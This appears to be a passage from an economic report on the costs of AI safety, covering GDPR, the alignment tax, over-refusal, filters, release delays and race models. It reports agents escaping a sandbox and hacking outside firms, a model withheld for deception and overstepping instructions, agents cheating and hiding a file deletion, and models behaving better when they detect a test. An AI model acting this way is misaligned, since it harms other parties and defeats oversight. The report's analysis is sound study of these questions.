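European privacy law provides evidence of actual behaviour in a market close to AI. The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and restricted how companies collect and use personal data. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the law, and found that new app launches fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Their model implies that consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

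These are large effects on launches rather than intentions. But the law applied to the whole European market at once, so there was no similar group of exempt European apps to compare against, and anything else that changed in the app business in 2018 could be part of the explanation. Some of the apps that disappeared may have depended on collecting data their users would rather have kept private, and in those cases the law worked as intended.

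GDPR may also have helped other companies deploy AI, such as Mastercard, whose AI governance grew out of its GDPR work. A large payments company can spread the cost of compliance over billions of transactions and reuse the well-organised data afterwards, while a developer with one free app can do neither. Small firms also cut their plans most in the experiment on AI regulation. Regulation could therefore increase deployment at large firms and reduce it at small ones, which an average effect would not show.

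An AI law that applied only to firms above a certain size would allow a better test than any of the AI surveys. Researchers could compare how quickly firms just above and just below the cutoff deploy AI, since the two groups ought to be about equally well managed. Some firms might stay small to avoid the law, which would show up as an unusually large number of firms just under the cutoff. Researchers would also need a count of harm that wouldn't rise just because the law improved record-keeping, such as the compensation claims the California team used.

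## Does safety training make AI models less capable?

Companies that build AI models can measure one cost of safety more directly than companies that use them, because they can test a model before and after safety training. This training adjusts a finished model, usually by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals. In recent studies of small open models, the loss of general capability ranged from nothing measurable to about 31 points, with the largest loss following a crude form of the training. But some methods that avoid this loss make models refuse more harmless requests.

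### What the alignment tax measures

Write $\Phi$ for a model's average score on general tests, such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as

$$\text{alignment tax} = \Phi(\text{before safety training}) - \Phi(\text{after safety training})$$

If a score falls from 60% to 57%, the tax is 3 points. If the score rises, this formula gives a negative tax, but *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) counts it as zero.

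An alignment tax doesn't necessarily make a model less useful to the deployer. A bank might well prefer the model that scores 57% if the other one sometimes helps customers commit fraud. Many studies also start with a model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests, so they measure how further safety training affects capability, not the effect of all the model's safety training.

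*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on the tax to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. Developers were then starting to train models on human feedback, which means that people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), this training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

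In 2022, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human feedback to make InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training lowered the model's scores on some tests but greatly improved the product. It taught the model to follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, so neither effect came from safety training alone.

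### A model that lost half its accuracy

The largest recent losses in capability come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful requests. One version paired each request with a short, fixed line of thought and an immediate refusal. The other used a dataset called SafeChain, which has long chains of thought.

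| s1.1-32B | Competition maths (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | General maths (MATH500) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

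Training on short refusals produced an alignment tax of 30.9 points (63.4 − 32.5). Harmful answers almost disappeared, but the model did worse on all three tests than it had before any reasoning training. The refusal training took ten minutes on eight high-end chips.

SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points and halved the rate of harmful answers. It lost 0.24 points of accuracy for each point it cut from that rate, compared with 0.52 for short refusals. This doesn't prove that SafeChain is the better method. If the first reductions in harm are the easiest, as with the first few safety tests a firm runs, any method that stopped halfway would look efficient.

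Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more models, measuring accuracy only on GPQA. Training on short refusals lowered each model's accuracy by about 15 points. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's accuracy by 8 points and didn't make it safer, as its harmful answers rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%. The other model, a DeepSeek model, lost only 1 point. SafeChain's examples originally came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training does less damage when the examples resemble what the model would write itself.

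The 31-point loss is better read as a warning about careless training than as an estimate of what leading developers lose. Huang and colleagues call their procedure simplified. They also quote DeepSeek's account of its R1 model, in which a final stage trains for harmlessness and helpfulness while also refining the model's reasoning.

### Why newer methods lose less

A model uses many of the same parameters to solve equations and to decide whether to refuse a request, so changing them for one purpose can disturb the other. One remedy is to mix ordinary material into the safety training, but Sun and colleagues found that this more than doubled training time, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes, and weakened the safety gains.

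Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead look for changes to the model that don't affect ordinary tasks. For example, a tiny part of a model might multiply two inputs by two parameters and add the results. If the second input is always zero during mathematics, a developer can change the second parameter without affecting any mathematical answer. The change might still affect how the model handles a request for help with a crime. To find such changes, Niu and colleagues run 1,000 samples of common-sense, mathematical and coding tasks through the model. They then restrict safety training to those changes. In real models the relevant inputs are close to zero rather than exactly zero, so the protection is approximate.

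Sun and colleagues' method, orthogonal gradient projection, calculates at intervals which parameter changes would most affect performance on small sets of general material. At each training step, it removes the part of the safety update that would make those changes. If safety training pushes the model north-east, but moving east would harm its general ability, the model moves north.

*SafeSteer*, from Li, An and colleagues (2026), identifies about 50 words and word fragments typical of refusals, such as "illegal" and "unethical", and changes only their probabilities during training. The training needs only 100 harmful requests.

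All three teams tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows averages over each team's own tests, so rows from different teams aren't comparable.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General tests, before and after | Safety, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: ordinary safety training | 56.9 → 51.8 | Safety score 55.8 → 88.4 |
| Sun and colleagues: with orthogonal gradient projection | 56.9 → 55.0 | Safety score 55.8 → 87.8 |
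| Niu and colleagues: null-space method | 58.9 → 59.1 | Harmful answers 10.7% → 3.2% |
| Li and colleagues: *SafeSteer* | 68.9 → 69.2 | Harmful answers 4.6% → 1.5% |

Sun and colleagues' comparison is the most informative because it holds the safety gain nearly constant. Their method cut the capability loss from 5.1 points to 1.9, and from 6.3 to 1.4 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It took about 60% longer than plain training in the one setting they timed, but a developer spends that extra time only once, whereas a less capable model would affect users every day.

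A low tax means little if the training hasn't made the model safer, because a method that barely changes a model will also barely change its general scores. When Li and colleagues tested the null-space method on four models, general scores hardly moved, but harmful answers fell on only one of them. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate of harmful answers went from 4.6% to 4.7%. This isn't a decisive refutation, since Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method and their test conditions differed from Niu and colleagues'.

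### Letting a model correct its own answers

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea that unfamiliar training examples cause the loss of capability. The model first writes its own answer to a request. A frozen copy of the model, given an additional instruction to be safe, then calculates how likely it would have been to choose each word. Training moves the model towards the copy's choices.

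Almost nothing changes where the two already agree. They disagree mostly within the first ten words or word fragments of an answer, especially over openers such as "Sure" and "Certainly", because the opening determines whether the model helps or refuses. Training on whole written examples, by contrast, spreads the correction across the entire answer, including reasoning that needed no correction.

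Fu and colleagues compared three kinds of training on five open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the five, the results were:

| Training | Reasoning and coding tests | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 54.1% | 0.3% |
| Copying another model's safe answers (SafeChain) | 63.8% | 41.3% | 1.8% |
| Copying the model's own safe answers | 64.8% | 17.2% | 17.7% |
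| Correcting answers as the model writes them | 67.9% | 12.5% | 11.3% |

The last method reduced harmful answers the most and had an average safety tax of only 0.4 points. Two of the five models scored higher on the general tests afterwards. These results are hard to reconcile with the 2025 survey's definition of the safety tax, under which safety training "inevitably" sacrifices general performance.

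### Safety from the start

A developer can also avoid overwriting existing abilities by teaching good behaviour while the model is still learning everything else. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For one of them, about 1% of the training text was invented documents, such as news stories and research papers, in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high.

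The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, for example whether to accept being shut down. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions about topics the documents hadn't specifically covered, the figures were 40% and 6%. The difference persisted after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

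The model trained with the documents scored an average of 4 percentage points lower than the ordinary model on seven general tests. Adding the documents only near the end of training reduced the gap to 2 points and kept most of the benefit. Each model took about 20,000 hours of chip time, so Tice and colleagues couldn't train several copies to see how much scores vary by chance. Some of the difference in scores may therefore be noise.

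### How far small models are a guide

Almost all of these measurements come from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the leading commercial ones. The tax may shrink as models grow. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen models on their own safe answers, the smallest lost 7.4 points, the next 3.6 and the largest 0.7. In 2022, Anthropic reported that training with human feedback lowered its small models' test scores but raised some of its larger models' scores. A larger model can still lose a lot, though. Huang and colleagues' model was four times the size of Fu and colleagues' largest and lost 31 points.

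All of these studies except Tice and colleagues' measure safety mainly by whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the result depends on how hard someone tries to get around the refusals. Fu and colleagues tried many human-written tricks on their largest Qwen model after training. Only 0.7% of attempts succeeded, but at least one trick worked for 62% of the harmful tasks. None of the tests would show whether a model working as an agent hides its mistakes or exceeds its permissions. Preventing such behaviour could reduce capability more or less than teaching refusals does.

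### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep its full score in mathematics and still become less useful by refusing requests it should answer. In Fu and colleagues' table, correcting answers as the model writes them nearly eliminated the loss in reasoning but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0.3% to 11.3%. The alignment tax formula does not capture this loss unless the general tests include harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse.

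Those harmless requests came from a collection built to test resistance to misuse, so models probably refuse everyday requests less often. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose only from 1.1% to 2.6%.

Even a small increase in refusals of harmless requests matters when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day, ten of them harmful. At Fu and colleagues' rates, the training would prevent about four harmful answers a day, but it would also cause between 150 (at the XSTest rate) and 1,100 (at the higher rate) extra refusals of harmless requests. That could be worthwhile if the four answers would have helped somebody make a weapon, but probably not if they would have contained swear words.

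Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety tests and found that models with higher scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests had lower scores on a test of answering harmless requests that look suspicious. The correlations were about −0.7.

Training can reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals. Fu and colleagues' method produced fewer harmful answers, and fewer needless refusals on average, than training the model to copy its own safe answers. This may be because the method's frozen copy of the model gets an instruction to be helpful whenever a request is harmless. However, needless refusals rose from 8% to 21% on one of the five models.

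### The cost of filters

A developer can leave the model unchanged and use a second model to screen its inputs and outputs. This avoids the alignment tax, but Sun and colleagues point out that such filters always add delay and complexity.

The extra computing a safety filter needs depends on its size relative to the model it checks. As a rough rule, the computing needed to process a word grows in proportion to a model's parameters. Li and colleagues judged answers with Llama Guard 4, a filter with 12 billion parameters. If it read every request and answer handled by a 7-billion-parameter model, it would use about 1.7 times as much computing as that model. For a 400-billion-parameter model, it would add only 3%. Filtering may therefore raise computing costs by a much larger proportion for a small company running a small model than for a leading developer.

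In early 2025, Anthropic reported that filters designed to block requests about dangerous weapons increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Its 2026 version also uses tiered review, but with software as the reviewer. It runs a quick check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a filter that uses more computation. Anthropic reported that this version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

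### When "safer" just means "more capable"

Comparisons between finished models can give the opposite impression, that safety and capability go together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether common safety tests measure anything other than capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Their capability score was the weighted combination of these results that best separated the models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models look safer.

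| Test | Property it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
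| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

General tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first three safety tests correlate with capability about as strongly as another general test would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined correlate strongly with capability. This allows what they call safetywashing, where a developer builds a larger model and advertises its higher scores on these tests as progress on safety.

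The line between capability tests and safety tests can be arbitrary. Huang and colleagues used GPQA to measure how much reasoning ability models lost in safety training. Other researchers use the same questions to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, which counts as safety research. Researchers could therefore report a lower GPQA score as an alignment tax in one paper and as a loss of safety in another.

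A safety test can correlate with capability and still measure something that matters. A model that reads medical notes more accurately will make fewer dangerous mistakes, which benefits patients whether the improvement comes from safety work or general capability. Ren and colleagues reply that such problems will shrink anyway as models improve, so safety researchers should work on those that won't. They also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that the same knowledge of chemistry helps both a tutor and a poisoner, so no test of the model alone can determine how safe it is.

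Later work supports the narrower claim that safety scores should be interpreted separately, but not the claim that safety and capability are the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that its eight tests measured three distinct abilities, and that strictness about harmful requests was almost unrelated to performance on TruthfulQA. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 tests, found that tests of the same capability usually rank models alike, while tests of the same safety property often don't. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that some safety scores for AI agents rose with capability, while one tended to fall as capability rose. The study did not infer a single "safety" factor behind these scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, recommends reporting capability and safety separately instead of combining them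 in one score.

General capability can confound comparisons between AI models, just as good management can confound comparisons between companies. A well-funded developer can build a more capable model and also give it more thorough safety training. Suppose thorough safety training lowers a rich developer's model from 85 to 80 on a capability test, while brief safety training lowers a poor developer's model from 45 to 42. The safer model is still far more capable, even though safety training lowered both scores.

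*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, which it presents as evidence that reasoning helps with safety. But two of the three came from OpenAI, whose safety training could explain much of the result. Huang and colleagues compared s1.1-32B with the model it was built from and found that reasoning training had raised the share of harmful answers from 17% to 60%. Comparing finished models can help a customer choose between them, but a developer deciding how much safety training to do needs to compare the same model before and after training.

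## Does safety slow the companies that build the leading models?

Safety problems delayed OpenAI's models several times in the second half of 2026, by weeks or months. At least one delay followed an accident that better safeguards might have prevented.

### What held up OpenAI

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier in September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the cancelled model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

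OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra. This is only a rough measure of the delay. OpenAI may have always planned to release GPT-6.2 in November, in which case customers missed one intermediate version and got the next on time. But if engineers stopped work on GPT-6.2 to find out what had gone wrong with GPT-6.1, it may have been late too.

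It's also hard to say what the cancellation achieved. GPT-6.2 Astra did very well in outside tests of whether AI agents cheat, but customers can't compare it with a model that OpenAI never released.

An accident in July gives some idea of the damage that releasing an unsafe model could do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents also got into four other services, according to Fortune (2026).

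OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by earning rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing the company's systems. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. More than two months later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* discussed how to resume frontier training with stronger defences.

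A lack of safety measures caused this delay, even though anyone counting delays would attribute it to safety. Before the accident, OpenAI did not monitor all training runs in which models used tools. If it had, the monitors might have caught the agents and the company might have avoided the pause. Similarly, when surveyed companies blame delays on "governance concerns", the cause could be safety measures or a lack of them.

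However, monitoring continuously uses computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what it takes to run the models being monitored. Suppose that running the model accounts for half the computing power in a training run and updating its parameters for the other half. Monitoring then adds 10% to the total, so a company with a fixed supply of chips completes about 9% less training, equivalent to losing nearly five weeks a year. To save more time than it uses, monitoring would have to prevent more than two two-week pauses every year. The case for monitoring is stronger if it also prevents a long hold on the largest run, and stronger still if we count the damage to Hugging Face, though OpenAI doesn't bear all of that damage.

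Another delay came from the model's abilities rather than its behaviour. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets which dangers OpenAI tests for and which safeguards those dangers require. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1. TechSpot reports that OpenAI slowed the release for this reason, though the model came out within about six weeks of the first warning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

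### Older delays and shorter tests

Developers have held models back for safety since at least 2019.

| Model | Delay | What the developer did in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February to November 2019 | Released larger and larger versions while looking for misuse |
| The first Claude (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Used the model for safety research |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 to March 2023 | Tested the model and trained it to be safer |
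| OpenAI's open-weight models | July to August 2025 | Ran extra tests on high-risk uses |

Claude's delay may have been the most expensive. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, before Anthropic had released Claude, and ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot. Anthropic explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It had held Claude back partly to avoid speeding up the race between developers, and the benefit of that restraint would have gone mostly to other people. We can't tell how many customers Anthropic lost, because Claude might not have caught on in 2022 even if it had been released.

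The benefits are no easier to measure. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the staged release worked or that the model had never been very dangerous. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests. But GPT-4 was also more capable, so some of that improvement may have come from its capability rather than the extra months of work.

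Withholding a model makes the most sense when other people can use the delay to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, which it hadn't released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios. Software makers can use every week before attackers get a similar tool to fix such flaws. But most of the benefit goes to people who use the software, many of whom will never pay Anthropic.

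Other developers' launches can also lead a company to shorten its tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, compared with months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. That same month, OpenAI described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. Automation could well make most testing faster without making it worse, but a fixed set of tests might miss dangers that take people two months to discover.

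Frequent releases also mean that a delay of any given length takes up more of the time a new model spends ahead of its rivals. Four weeks of testing takes up 4% of a two-year lead but nearly half of a two-month lead. Developers could therefore have a growing reason to cut tests even if the tests never get longer.

### Do safer developers build better models?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which independent experts grade developers. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and gave none more than a C+. The experts looked mostly at what each company does and discloses, such as its risk assessments, safety policy and protection for whistleblowers.

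On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which instead measures what the models do. One of its tests records how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

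| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Developer's grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | C+ |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | C |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | C |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI, now SpaceXAI | 50.9% | D |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | C |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also build some of the most capable models, which might suggest that safety work helps a company get ahead.

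There are too few leading developers to show whether safety spending slows them down. OpenAI and Anthropic can also pay for more chips and attract better researchers than most of their rivals, which makes the effect of safety spending hard to isolate. With only five developers, a formula that assigns a weight to each one's money, talent, age and safety spending, plus a constant, can almost always match their capability scores exactly, even if the scores are random numbers. Adding more models from the same five companies doesn't help much, because one company's models share staff, data and training methods. Capability gains can also be passed off as safety gains, which is called safetywashing, because a more capable model can look safer simply by making fewer mistakes.

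A company's grade is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave, because models from the same company can differ widely. The cheating rates of Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 55 percentage points apart, a larger gap than the 50 points between OpenAI's model and Grok. Google's wealth and overall safety policy can't easily explain the difference between two of its own models. Those models may differ in size, generation and training, and Google may have put more effort into stopping Neon from cheating. Even within the Gemini 4 generation, Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon, though Gray Swan dates the two only six days apart.

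This comparison also doesn't show that less cheating makes a model more capable. As with safety training, showing that would require comparing the same model with and without the measures against cheating.

The smaller gaps in the table may mean very little. Gray Swan averages results across 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could account for the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, though not for Grok's 50.9%.

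Some models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). In peralice's wider set of tests, another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, whereas Gray Swan gave both models the same rate. The work took only a few days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that rankings depend on how obvious a test is.

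### A race in which safety costs speed

Developers would invest in safety without persuasion if it paid for itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models why they might still invest too little.

In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, $s$, between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus $s$, and the fastest team wins. If the winner chose safety $s$, the AI causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, $1-e$ if another team wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number $e$ measures the rivalry between teams, so a team doesn't mind losing if $e=0$ and considers losing as bad as a disaster if $e=1$.

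Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake it with safety just below $s-\Delta$. The follower then expects to get about $s-\Delta$, compared with $s(1-e)$ if it accepts defeat. Overtaking is worthwhile when

$$s-\Delta > s(1-e), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

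So the leader can afford safety of at most $\Delta/e$, or 1 if that is smaller.

| Leader's advantage ($\Delta$) | Rivalry ($e$) | Most safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Both teams know that a disaster would ruin them, but the leader still takes a large risk because it fears being overtaken more than it fears disaster. Adding teams can increase the danger, partly because the runner-up is then likely to be closer behind. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Teams that know they are almost level have a reason to cut safety to the minimum, which they wouldn't have if they didn't know where they stood.

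The model assumes that safety work slows a team down, so it can't be evidence that safety work does so. If safety made a team faster, no team in the model would skimp on it. The model also assumes that one team wins everything, but several AI companies now earn large revenues. Second place is therefore worth more than it is in the model, which should weaken the pressure to skimp on safety. Still, the model explains why a company might delay a release by three weeks when it is far ahead but by only three days when it isn't.

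### When better safety research leads to more risk

*Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (2021), by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues, models how AI developers respond to safety research. Each developer divides its effort between safety and performance. Higher performance improves its chance of beating competitors but makes the system harder to keep safe, and a disaster harms everyone. When researchers find an easier way to make AI safe, developers may use some of the gain to increase performance, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. The discovery can therefore reduce risk by less than expected, or even increase it.

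Suppose a developer can build a cautious model worth 100 or an ambitious one worth 120, and earns nothing if there is a disaster. A new safety technique then halves the risk of disaster from each.

| | Risk before | Expected value before | Risk after | Expected value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 10% | **90** | 5% | 95 |
| Ambitious model | 30% | 84 | 15% | **102** |

Before the discovery, the developer does better with the cautious model and runs a 10% risk. Afterwards, it does better with the ambitious model and runs a 15% risk. The technique makes the developer richer and speeds up AI progress, so safety research and performance are complements here, but it also puts everyone else in more danger.

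Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, makes the optimistic version of this argument in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He writes that safety "is what allows progress to go further and benefit more people". Safety may well allow progress to go further, but whether more people benefit depends on how much of the extra safety developers offset by choosing more dangerous models. With other numbers, the developer in the example would have kept the cautious model and everyone would have gained, so the example shows only that either outcome is possible.

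### A private loss and a public gain

Developers can also underinvest in safety when there is no race, because they don't collect all of its benefits. Suppose a safety step costs a developer 3, saves it 2 in accidents of its own, and saves other people 10. The step is a tax on the developer, which loses 1 by taking it, even though society as a whole gains 9. A company that cares only about profit will skip it.

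Competition changes the result if some of the other people are rival developers. After a serious accident at one company, customers may distrust all AI and governments may restrict every developer. Suppose 5 of the 10 goes to a single rival and 5 to the public, and the rival faces the same choice. Each cell shows the first developer's gain, then the second's.

| | Second developer takes the step | Second developer skips it |
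|---|---|---|
| **First developer takes the step** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **First developer skips it** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each developer gains 1 more by skipping the step, whatever the other does. But if both skip it, each gets 0, when each would have got 4 if both had taken it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios compares the situation of AI developers to one. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

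Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the petition's signatories mostly want the option to slow down later rather than a pause now. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped word the petition.

A rule that makes both developers take the step benefits them only because each is harmed by the other's accidents. If all 10 went to the public, the rule would leave each developer worse off by 1, and both would presumably oppose it. Developers do ask for shared rules, which is some evidence that they expect to bear part of the harm. But they may also hope that a rule will hurt a rival more than themselves, or want credit for supporting a law that may never pass.

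### How much of the benefit comes back to the developer?

The usual reply is that a careful developer gets some of the 10 back, because it may win customers who want a safer product, avoid lawsuits and gain a better reputation. In the example, it breaks even if it recovers 1 of the 10. If it acts alone and loses another 2 because customers leave for a rival's earlier launch, it has to recover 3. The step can therefore be profitable even when most of the benefit goes to others, and a shared rule makes that easier by removing the loss of 2.

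Customers are most likely to pay for safety that protects them. A company whose agent deletes an employee's files has a direct reason to switch to a model that cheats less. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers make weapons. Lehane argues, plausibly, that people and institutions won't adopt AI they don't trust, but gives no figures on whether safer models sell better. Researchers could use Gray Swan's tracker to test this by checking whether business customers moved away from Grok or Gemini 3.8 Flash after December 1. Even if customers do pay for safety, Tsoy's model of AI supply chains suggests that the AI developer keeps only part of what that safety is worth to them.

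Liability works only if victims know who harmed them. Lehane writes that OpenAI wants the law to require prompt written notice when a developer's model breaks into another organisation's systems and gains significant access. Without such a rule, a developer could cause damage worth 10 and pay for none of it because nobody traced it back. But notice alone doesn't compensate victims, and some of the worst possible harms would cost more than any company could pay.

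OpenAI's own behaviour in 2026 is better evidence that developers bear some of the cost of unsafe models. It cancelled a finished model and paused training when rivals could have gained from the delay. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company describes the pause as having a competitive cost. Reputation may have been one reason for it, and personal alarm another, since Altman called the July accident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". OpenAI also faced political pressure. TechSpot notes that just over a week before the company announced it would slow down, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action against companies that didn't.

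This evidence comes from one company after a widely publicised accident. We would learn more from a developer that accepted a long delay to prevent harm nobody would have traced back to the developer, but such cases are hard to observe.

### Safety policies under competition

Outsiders can test whether competition weakens safety by comparing dated versions of companies' written safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, criticized the clause, according to Fortune (2025).

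Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception since October 2024. In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had also dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that stopping while competitors pushed ahead wouldn't help anyone.

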